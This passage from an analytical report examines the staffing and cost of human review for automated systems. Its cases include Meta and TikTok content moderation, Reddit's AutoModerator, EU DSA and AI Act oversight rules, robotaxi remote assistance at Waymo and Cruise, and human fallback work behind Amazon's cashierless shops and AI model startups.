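Facebook's rules also grew longer. In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick describes early moderators who worked from about a page of instructions and were told to remove whatever made them feel bad. The first full draft of written rules ran to 15,000 words. Longer rules may well make decisions more consistent, but reviewers have to learn them, consult them and relearn them whenever they change.

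In April 2018, Facebook published its internal guidelines and began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts. Appeals, like quality checks and specialist queues, can require a second decision on the same post. Facebook doubled its number of reviewers later that year, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the hiring was for these extra steps.

Reviewers' decisions also serve as labels for training software. The language models that now do much of Meta's moderation learned from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Some labeling work should remain even as the models replace reviewers, because when a platform changes a rule, some old labels become wrong and someone has to make new ones.

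### Reddit's AutoModerator

Volunteers moderate each community, or *subreddit*, on the discussion site Reddit. Many use AutoModerator, a bot that deletes or reports posts according to rules the volunteers write, such as a list of banned words. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators about the bot.

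An interview study of Reddit's AutoModerator found that it made moderation more efficient but also changed what moderators do. Because the bot matches words, it cannot tell an insult from a friendly joke that uses the same word, so people have to restore posts it wrongly removed. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that "Humans still have to clean up after it." Someone must also write and update the rules, and moderators lacked tools for checking how well a rule was working. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) summarises the study as finding that AutoModerator may add unnecessary work as well as save some. The study's sixteen interviews cannot show whether it adds more work than it saves.

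He, Hong and Raghu (2025) examined 156 subreddits in *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* and estimated that volunteer moderators did 20.9% more policing of posts after their community adopted bots. The increase was concentrated in subjective rules, which require a person to judge tone or intent. In larger communities, volunteers also explained their decisions more, and volunteers were more likely to stay on as moderators.

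This is one of the clearer cases of review growing after automation, but the reviewers are volunteers who are free to stop. When a bot takes over deleting spam, a volunteer may enjoy spending the freed time on harder cases, and nobody has to pay for that time. A company that pays moderators by the hour could instead cut their hours to save money. As with Copilot Reviewer, the timing of adoption may also explain part of the increase, if communities adopt bots just as they start to attract more trouble.

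Volunteers can also refuse the extra work. Lai and colleagues ran an AI model on a subreddit to report toxic comments, and the moderators asked them to turn it off because too many of the reports were wrong. The researchers then had people decide beforehand where to trust the model. Participants looked through examples, picked keywords around which the model seemed reliable, and let it act only on comments containing them. In an experiment with 240 online workers, a smaller share of the model's flags were wrong with these restrictions than without them. The restricted model also did better than keyword rules alone when it had learned from the same kind of comments, but worse when it had been trained on other material. With this approach, people write rules instead of judging individual comments, so their hours don't rise with volume, but neither the model nor a person checks comments that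 contain none of the keywords.

### The human role that European law requires

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets users complain to a platform about its decision to remove a post, suspend an account, or leave up something they reported. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt.

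The rule lets platforms fully automate the first decision and requires human review only after someone complains, so the number of complaints is an important term in the cost identity. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them (about 98 million) without human review. If users contested 1% of these automated removals and each complaint took 2 minutes, TikTok would need about 45 people to review them, at the 120 productive hours a month assumed for the invented platform. If users contested 10% and each complaint took 5 minutes, it would need more than 1,100 people, or 30% of its EU moderators. The labour saved by automating first decisions therefore depends on how often users complain.

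The law also sets no minimum time for the person's review. A system could draft a verdict on each complaint while a qualified employee approves the drafts in batches. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as supervision, but it would serve the rule's purpose poorly. Baum and Laux's warning about perfunctory approval at a gate applies here too.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by an EU country, although the body's decisions do not bind the platform. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it hears disputes about removed posts, pages and groups, suspended accounts, and posts a platform has left up. The people who decide these cases review the platforms' decisions, but the platforms do not employ them or include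 them in their headcounts.

Under Article 42, the largest platforms must also report how many people moderate content for the EU, broken down by official language. They may report zero for a language. Kroet reports that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024. It had also cut the number of moderators for English, French and German while adding people without an assigned language. Its total number of moderators rose by 67, but French speakers whose posts needed careful reading may have been worse off.

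*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares filings from six companies with estimates of how much people post in each language. It found that the smaller platforms left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. It also found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. Neither gap can be seen from the total number of moderators.

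Comparing companies over time is harder. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) notes that the company could not always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services, and the Instagram report has a similar note. Adding the figures from the two reports may therefore result in some double-counting.

Local law in a few countries requires Meta to block content automatically and at scale, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Worldwide, Meta restricted over 27 million items for legal reasons in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half.

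### What the latest filings report

The share of removals that TikTok automated hardly changed between its last two reports, and neither did the size of its moderation staff. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU, 93.8% of them automatically. A person took part in the other 7 million or so. In the following half-year, people took part in about 6 million removals, and TikTok had roughly 60 more moderators.

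Six million removals among 3,738 moderators is about 1,640 each in six months, or 63 a week. At 2 minutes each, those would take a moderator about two hours a week. Even if a removal takes much longer than that, moderators must spend most of their time on work that doesn't end in a removal, such as reviewing posts they decide to leave up, handling complaints and checking quality. The number of removals is therefore not enough to judge whether TikTok has too many moderators or too few.

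According to Social Media Today, TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". The remaining 2.4% is about 2.5 million mistaken decisions in six months. If TikTok counts a removal as correct whenever nobody contests it, the real number of mistakes is higher.

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions after users complained in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission's database recorded about 3.8 billion decisions in half a year. At that rate, platforms would make about 15 billion in two years, so they reversed about 0.3%. This figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong, since most people whose comment disappears never complain, and some never notice.

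The outside bodies see a much smaller and more contentious set of cases. Appeals Centre Europe received over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Euronews (2026). In 1,400 of them, it reviewed a platform's decision to leave up content that a user had reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform 70% of the time. People who go to an outside body usually have a strong case or strong feelings, so this is not the platforms' overall error rate. But 70% is high even for a selected group, and these decisions had already passed whatever checks the platforms applied. Some errors of this kind may therefore come from the platforms' standards or from hurried review, which another check by the same staff might not correct.

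KPMG compared the outside audits that the DSA requires and reported that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, particularly complaint handling. It did not say how many of these failures were due to a lack of staff.

### TikTok's cuts

TikTok laid off about 500 moderators in Malaysia in 2024. In 2025 it announced cuts of around 150 in Berlin, where it closed the trust and safety department, and around 300 in London. In *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI*, Thubron describes the London cuts as part of a worldwide reorganisation that combined greater use of AI with a move to regional centres such as Lisbon and Dublin.

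AI was not the only possible reason for the London job cuts. TikTok announced them a week before staff were to vote on joining a union, and the Communication Workers Union accused the company of trying to stop them. If TikTok moved some of the work to Dublin, cheaper or non-unionised moderators may have replaced Londoners without any change in the amount of human review.

The layoffs reported in the news also explain little of the fall in TikTok's EU moderator count. The count dropped by 2,680 between early 2024 and late 2025, and the Berlin layoffs account for at most 150 of that. Staff in London or Malaysia may have handled some EU posts, but even if all 950 people in the three announcements did, about 1,700 of the drop would be unexplained. TikTok may have ended contracts with outside firms, left vacancies unfilled, or changed whom it counts. The headcount doesn't show which of these happened,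 so it can't establish whether human review shrank.

The increase of 64 (1.7%) in early 2026 may mean that the cuts are over, or it may be noise. The number of users grew faster in the same half-year.

### Meta's cuts

Meta ended a contract with Telus, a Canadian company that had moderated its content in Barcelona since 2018. This affected 2,059 workers, according to the Spanish union CCOO, cited in Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. The article also says that AI was already doing about 90% of Meta's moderation at the time. Meta said that ending the contract would not reduce its capacity to review content.

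Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years and use more advanced AI once the AI consistently did better than its existing methods. It expected AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still make the most important decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. They would also design, train and evaluate the AI.

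The Financial Times reported in June that language models had already replaced people for about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company planned to raise this to over 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, but Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, dates it to 2026. If the 2026 date is right, Meta moved half of its requests in under six months and had little time to find out how the models performed on rare cases.

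This 50% is consistent with the 90% from Barcelona, because the 90% is a share of all moderation and the 50% is a share of what used to go to people. If software already did 90% of the work and then took over half of the rest, it would be doing 95%.

Neither figure is a share of staff. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, wrongly refers to staff, but the article is about review tasks. Suppose a person needs 1 minute to review each request that software could take over and 3 minutes to review each of the others. Automating half of the requests would then reduce review hours by only a quarter. To reduce them by 90%, Meta would have to automate many of the difficult cases too. At the time of the report, user appeals usually still went to people.

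Meta employees told The Guardian that by November they were working in "skeleton teams" and some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports instead that teams kept a half or two-thirds of their staff, which seems to confuse the share cut with the share remaining. One employee said they had tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

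These are anonymous employees' accounts of some teams, so they can't be converted into a new total to compare with the 15,000 of 2022. The job cuts that Meta considered shouldn't be added either, because they concerned the whole company. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a plan, since partly abandoned, to have AI agents do much of employees' daily work under the supervision of small groups of staff, which if anything would have created a new kind of reviewer.

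### Whether the software makes fewer mistakes

The employees said that the AI misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts it should have left up. Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations.

Nobody outside Meta has verified these figures. Infobae found no description of how the company ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Meta gave the same two percentages in June, when Ekonomichna Pravda described the tests as preliminary, so the November statement may contain no new evidence.

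The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose that of every 100 mistakes human reviewers make, 80 are on posts in English and 20 are on posts in other languages. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in English and 15% more in the other languages, it makes 64 and 23, or 87 in total. That is 13% fewer mistakes overall, but the service is worse for everyone who doesn't write in English.

A small increase in the number of decisions can also cancel out an improvement of this size. If the software makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same. Since one attraction of AI is that it can examine far more posts than people can, the total could well go up. The employees made the similar point that each failure reaches more users because the AI works so much faster than a person.

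A test that compares AI with human reviewers needs a correct answer for each post. For hateful jokes or political insults, that answer must come from other people, presumably more senior ones with more time. If Meta keeps testing its systems, it needs to keep some of these people. Their work would appear in the accounts as research or quality control, even though they would be reading posts and ruling on them much as moderators do.

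In March, Meta published a longer list of results. For example, its AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and had stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. These are probably close to the best cases for software, because scammers repeat themselves and an account takeover leaves technical traces that a person can easily overlook. The results are weak evidence of how well software can judge satire. The scam detection also added coverage rather than taking work from reviewers, who had not been catching those attempts.

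Soon after the announcement, the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on some of the company's moderation decisions, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrible material. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, also urged Meta to publish its test results, with details for different cultures and conflict zones, and offered to assess the systems independently.

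So far, outside groups can offer only counts of complaints. Repro Uncensored, which monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 cases on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae. Such a count also rises when more people hear of the group, and it does not prove that a given removal was wrong or that AI made the decision.

The group's figures on appeals are more relevant to staffing. Users reported appealing in 296 cases across all the platforms it monitors, and the group could document a reply in only 98. It does not know how many of those replies came from a person. Meta points out that users can appeal, but its employees say it has become much harder to reach someone who can reverse a decision, even with a contact at the company. In June, the Oversight Board recommended more effective appeals, with human review of difficult cases.

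## What human review has cost in deployed systems

Companies that publish how many moderators they have rarely publish what those moderators cost. Most cost figures come from journalists, court settlements, government forecasts and a US senator's inquiry, and nearly all omit at least one term of the cost identity.

### What Facebook paid its contractors

In 2021, The New York Times found that Facebook had contracts worth at least $500 million a year with Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture employed more than a third of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers, according to the Irish Times reprint, *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*. That comes to roughly $100,000 a year per reviewer, which probably overstates the price of moderation because the contracts also covered other services.

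The figure for Cognizant, another contractor, is lower. When it left moderation in 2019, it expected to cut 6,000 jobs and lose at least $240 million in revenue, or $40,000 per job. If the $240 million was less than a full year's revenue, the yearly price per job was higher. A third contractor, TaskUs, reported in regulatory filings that Facebook paid it $150 million a year. This is the best-documented of the three amounts, but it has no matching headcount.

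These prices cover wages and the contractor's supervisors, offices and profit. They exclude the cost of Facebook's own employees who wrote the rules, trained the contractors and built the software.

One moderator in Austin told the newspaper that he reviewed 500 to 700 posts per shift, which allows 41 to 58 seconds per post in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If a reviewer costs $40,000 to $100,000 a year and works 240 shifts, that is $167 to $417 per shift, or 24 to 83 cents per post. More of that range comes from the reviewer's annual cost, which varies by a factor of 2.5, than from speed, which varies by a factor of 1.4. Accenture employees said that moderators could lose their jobs if they made mistakes more than 5% of the time, so someone else had to check a sample of their decisions too.

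Everest Group's *The Silent Partner Cleaning up Facebook for $500 Million a Year* gives the consultancy's forecast of $8.8 billion for the whole industry in 2022, about double the 2020 total. At the prices above, that would pay for 88,000 to 220,000 moderators.

Moderators receive much less than the contract price. The Verge reported in 2019 that Cognizant paid moderators in Phoenix $15 an hour, and TIME reported in 2022 that some moderators at a contractor in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour. The first figure is before tax and the second after, but the gap is still far larger than any likely difference in reviewing speed. But Facebook couldn't move all its work to the cheapest city, because moderators need to know the language and the local politics.

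### Harm to moderators

Moderators who look at violence and abuse all day can become ill. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors outside the United States and followed a smaller American group. In both groups, about 26% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% scored above the cutoff for probable depression.

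The American percentages are consistent with a group of only 19 moderators, so one person changes a result by about five points. But clinical interviewers rated these moderators' trauma symptoms as much more severe than those of data labellers and technical support staff. The international survey had no comparison group.

Gauthier and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, limiting how long people look at distressing material each day. If an employer cuts a moderator's reviewing time from six hours a day to four for the same pay, each post costs 50% more to review. The increase is smaller if she can spend the other two hours on harmless posts.

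Facebook paid $52 million in May 2020 to settle a lawsuit by American moderators. It had argued that it was not liable because contractors employed them, but it settled after the judge ruled against it. The settlement equals about five weeks of Facebook's payments to Accenture. It covers one lawsuit in one country, so it is a poor measure of what the harm to moderators cost. Moderators who needed treatment or could not work afterwards bore some of that cost themselves, and that share would not appear in either company's accounts.

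### The billions Meta may save

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta should save billions of dollars a year by replacing human reviewers with language models. Meta disputes the cost argument and points to the models' better results in its tests.

At $40,000 to $100,000 per reviewer, the 15,000 reviewers Facebook had in 2021 would have cost $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion a year, so dismissing that many people would not save Meta the reported $2 billion. The company may have had more reviewers by 2026 or paid more for each. The $2 billion figure may also include people Meta would otherwise have hired as volume grew. Not hiring them saves money but doesn't bring spending below last year's level.

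It is also unclear whether the figure is net of the cost of running the models. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and customer support, and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch replaces payments to Google with the cost of running Muse Spark in Meta's own data centres, a cost that outsiders will find harder to see.

### What European officials expected oversight to cost

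The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

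That last rule requires two people to review every item. For other systems, Article 14 sets no share of decisions that a person must check. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so the cost figures are still forecasts.

The best-known forecast comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote for the European Commission. They put human oversight at €7,764 a year for an average system:

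- €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time
- €500 for software
- €864 for 27 hours of staff time on hiring, software upgrades and training, at €32 an hour

Human oversight makes up about a quarter of the estimated €29,277 cost of meeting all five of the law's main requirements. The total is 17% of the assumed €170,000 value of a typical system.

A tenth of a post is about 200 hours a year, or 48 minutes per working day. The estimate does not depend on the number of decisions, so the overseer gets 48 minutes whether the system makes ten decisions a day or ten thousand. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know what kind of oversight would count as meaningful. Their examples range from requiring a person to approve the rejection of a benefit claim before it takes effect to putting a stop button in a driverless car.

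This example applies the cost identity to a hypothetical bank that uses AI to assess 20,000 loan applications a year. It excludes reviewers' breaks and idle time.

| Term | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 100% | 20 |
| Minutes per reviewed application | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Cost per hour of review | €32 | €64 | 2 |
| Yearly cost of review | €1,067 | €213,333 | 200 |

The share of applications that people review changes the total most. That share depends on whether the bank has a person review every application (in the loop) or supervise the system and step in when needed (on the loop). With the study's 200 hours, the bank could review 30% of applications at 2 minutes each, or 6% at 10 minutes each.

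The hourly rate has drawn more criticism than the missing review volume. At a workshop the researchers held, most experts said €32 an hour was too low for people who work in AI. Doubling the rate would double the cost, but a requirement to review every application could multiply the cost by 20.

The public argument was mostly about the cost to Europe as a whole. Renda and colleagues estimated about €1.5 billion for 2025, including the cost of certifying systems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used the Commission's assessment as a starting point and estimated €10.9 billion a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the think tank included the cost of setting up a quality-management system, and Commission staff considered this misleading because most AI companies already had one. The two sides also disagreed about how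 many systems would count as high-risk. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the original study, published a reply after headlines put the cost of the law at $36 billion.

For a company with 100 employees and one product, the study assumes a full-time post, at €62,400 a year, to maintain the quality management system and its documents. That is nearly ten times what it budgets for a person to oversee the AI, though its quality management figures are disputed.

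The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the European study more broadly for calculating only the cost of compliance, which leaves out higher prices for customers, any extra burden on small firms and any gain in public trust. A newer figure from industry is much higher. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, put the yearly cost at €300,000 in 2025, including €100,000 for personnel, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The association has an interest in a high number, and the personnel figure may cover more than oversight.

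### Remote assistants for robotaxis

When a driverless taxi meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can request advice from a remote human assistant. This is a borderline case of human review. At May Mobility, an American operator, the assistant may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. But the vehicle can still reject the advice, so the assistant doesn't make the final decision.

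A human reviewer can also introduce an error. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo has the largest driverless taxi service for which figures exist. Its *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines.

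The 70 assistants on duty are only part of Waymo's staff of assistants, though Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* treats them as all of it. Someone has to fill each seat for 168 hours a week. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives its assistants 12-hour shifts that average 42 hours a week (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla's assistants typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in the seat. To keep 70 seats filled, Waymo would need 280 people on Aurora's schedule, or 314 if each spent Tesla's 7.5 hours in the seat five days a week. Either figure is about one assistant for every ten cars, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

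### Whether the ratio fell

The usual comparison is with Cruise, a General Motors company that was running robotaxis in 2023. Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The difference between that ratio and one for every 43 isn't clear evidence of rapid progress, because the figures come from different companies, which may have counted vehicles differently.

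Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to each assistant on duty includes cars that are parked or charging. The fleet drove about four million miles a week. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were on the road at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. That is not much more than Cruise's 15 to 20, if Cruise counted only cars in service.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that people assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time, according to Gizmodo. At 15 to 20 cars per assistant, assistants would have been busy for 30% to 80% of their shifts. In queueing theory, idle time like the remainder helps keep waits short.

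Vogt also said that reducing assistance further wouldn't save much money. At a wage of $30 an hour, an assistant shared by 20 cars costs $1.50 per hour of driving, compared with $30 for a driver in each car. Sharing the assistant among 43 cars would save only another 80 cents. A company in this position has little financial reason to eliminate its last reviewers, even if its software keeps improving.

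The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, far more than the other two figures suggest (quoted on a mailing list by Nexa, 2023). Cruise's ratio of assistants on duty to vehicles implies that it employed only 0.2 to 0.3 assistants per vehicle, so most of these workers presumably did other jobs.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would cover 57 to 64 cars, while keeping the old ratio would require 93 to 105 assistants. Without a newer staff count, outsiders can't tell which is closer.

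In its letter to the senator, Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen "materially" and that it expected the improvement to continue, but gave no rate. It added that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they aren't equipped to handle as the service enters more cities. Requests per mile could fall in Phoenix and still rise across the whole fleet if cars in new cities make enough requests.

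Markey's office asked seven companies how often their human assistants step in, and all seven refused to say, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost of one intervention. The cost per ride is easier to estimate because the number of assistants on duty reflects how often the cars need help. The table uses Waymo's 400,000 rides a week and assumed wages, since Waymo has not published what it pays.

| Term | Low | High | High ÷ low |
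|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants on duty ("about 70") | 65 | 75 | 1.2 |
| Paid hours per hour on duty | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Loaded cost of a paid hour | $15 | $45 | 3 |
| Cost per ride | $0.45 | $1.98 | 4.4 |

The total cost depends most on pay, so employing half the assistants in the Philippines probably saves more than any plausible change to breaks or shift patterns. Even the high estimate is much lower than the cost of a driver, which would be about $20 per ride for someone paid $30 an hour and averaging 15 miles an hour.

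For the bank, the largest uncertainty was the share of cases people reviewed, since human review could mean anything from spot checks to a person on every case. For Waymo, whose staffing is already known, the largest uncertainty is wages. In a forecast for Waymo, the number of requests per mile could matter more than wages. If the fleet grew fivefold, Waymo would need nearly five times as many assistants if requests per mile stayed the same, but about as many as now if they fell by 80%.

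Weekly averages also obscure the cost of bad days. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, a surge in requests overwhelmed Waymo's assistants, and groups of cars stood still at intersections, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. To handle a tenfold rise in requests, Waymo would need hundreds of assistants on call who had little to do on ordinary days. Without them, it saves on wages, but passengers and other drivers have to wait when requests surge.

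Remote assistance is also a small part of the labour behind the cars. Jalopnik reports that about 70 people work at each Waymo depot, and that one contractor who parked and charged the cars earned $29 an hour. With at least one depot in each of 14 cities, Waymo would have nearly 1,000 depot workers, about three times the estimated number of remote assistants. Depot workers don't review anything, but an estimate of the jobs robotaxis have removed should account for them.

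### People behind shops and assistants

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops use cameras and sensors to identify what customers have taken, so nobody needs to queue at a till. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the system had needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said its staff mainly labelled video to train the system and confirmed only a small minority of purchases.

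The two jobs can overlap, because a person who watches a video to correct a receipt also produces a label. The amount of paid watching may therefore be similar whichever job it is called. But a company can cut back on labelling once the model is good enough, while reviews continue for as long as the software records some sales with low confidence. Amazon's reply gave no review rate to compare with the 700, so it doesn't show whether the rate fell as the shops spread.

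In autumn 2026, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, CNBC reported on three consumer AI assistant companies, Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo, that pay people to step in when their software cannot finish a task reliably. Marissa Mayer, who runs Dazzle, described a customer who wanted a broken window repaired and a glass top for a table. The AI confused the two kinds of glass and began working out whether the table top would fit the window before a person noticed the mistake.

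Dazzle's staff do human review when they check recommendations, but they also finish tasks. Wajo's workers do part of the job themselves, making phone calls and solving the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The difference affects cost because a check might take two minutes, while booking a doctor's appointment by phone can take twenty. If a person makes that call for one task in ten and checks the other nine, the calls take more than half of the human time.

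The report gives no staff numbers, prices or share of tasks that reach a person, so readers can't track the ratio of human labour to revenue over time. That ratio would matter under a flat monthly subscription, because a customer who sends twice as many difficult errands doubles the labour without paying more.

### Costs that don't appear in the accounts

When reviewers also do other work, their employer may not record the cost of review separately. In the large survey of developers at one company, the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. If 1,000 developers each spent 8 hours a week at a loaded cost of $100 an hour, review would cost about $37 million over 46 working weeks. That is near the top of the range for Waymo's remote assistance, $9 million to $41 million a year, but the developers' employer would record it only as salaries.

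Even salaries understate the cost of review if the reviewers could be doing something more valuable. Stenberg spent days sorting security reports for cURL when he could have been building something for the project. Waymo assigns collisions and calls with the police to its most senior assistants, who are then unavailable to supervise or train the others.

The cost of delay is equally hard to find in a budget. Companies must wait for certification before they can sell a product in the EU, which Renda and colleagues call a major opportunity cost but do not estimate. In software, the average time to merge a pull request rose by about three and a half days after the 700 companies introduced AI agents. If each day's delay costs a company $10 per pull request, the extra wait costs about $35, compared with $30 for half an hour of review at $60 an hour.

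Some training costs appear in the accounts, but often under another heading. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months, and Tesla takes an assistant off duty for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. Turnover makes these costs much larger. Six weeks of training takes up about 8% of an employee's paid time if they stay for 18 months, but 23% if they stay for six months.

Reviewers' experience also costs money to acquire. Aurora requires its assistants to have at least five years of driving history, and has retrained some of its own commercial truck drivers for the role. So far, it can hire people who learned to handle a truck in an unexpected road closure at another employer's expense. If driverless trucks replace most truck-driving jobs, Aurora may have to pay people to drive for practice.
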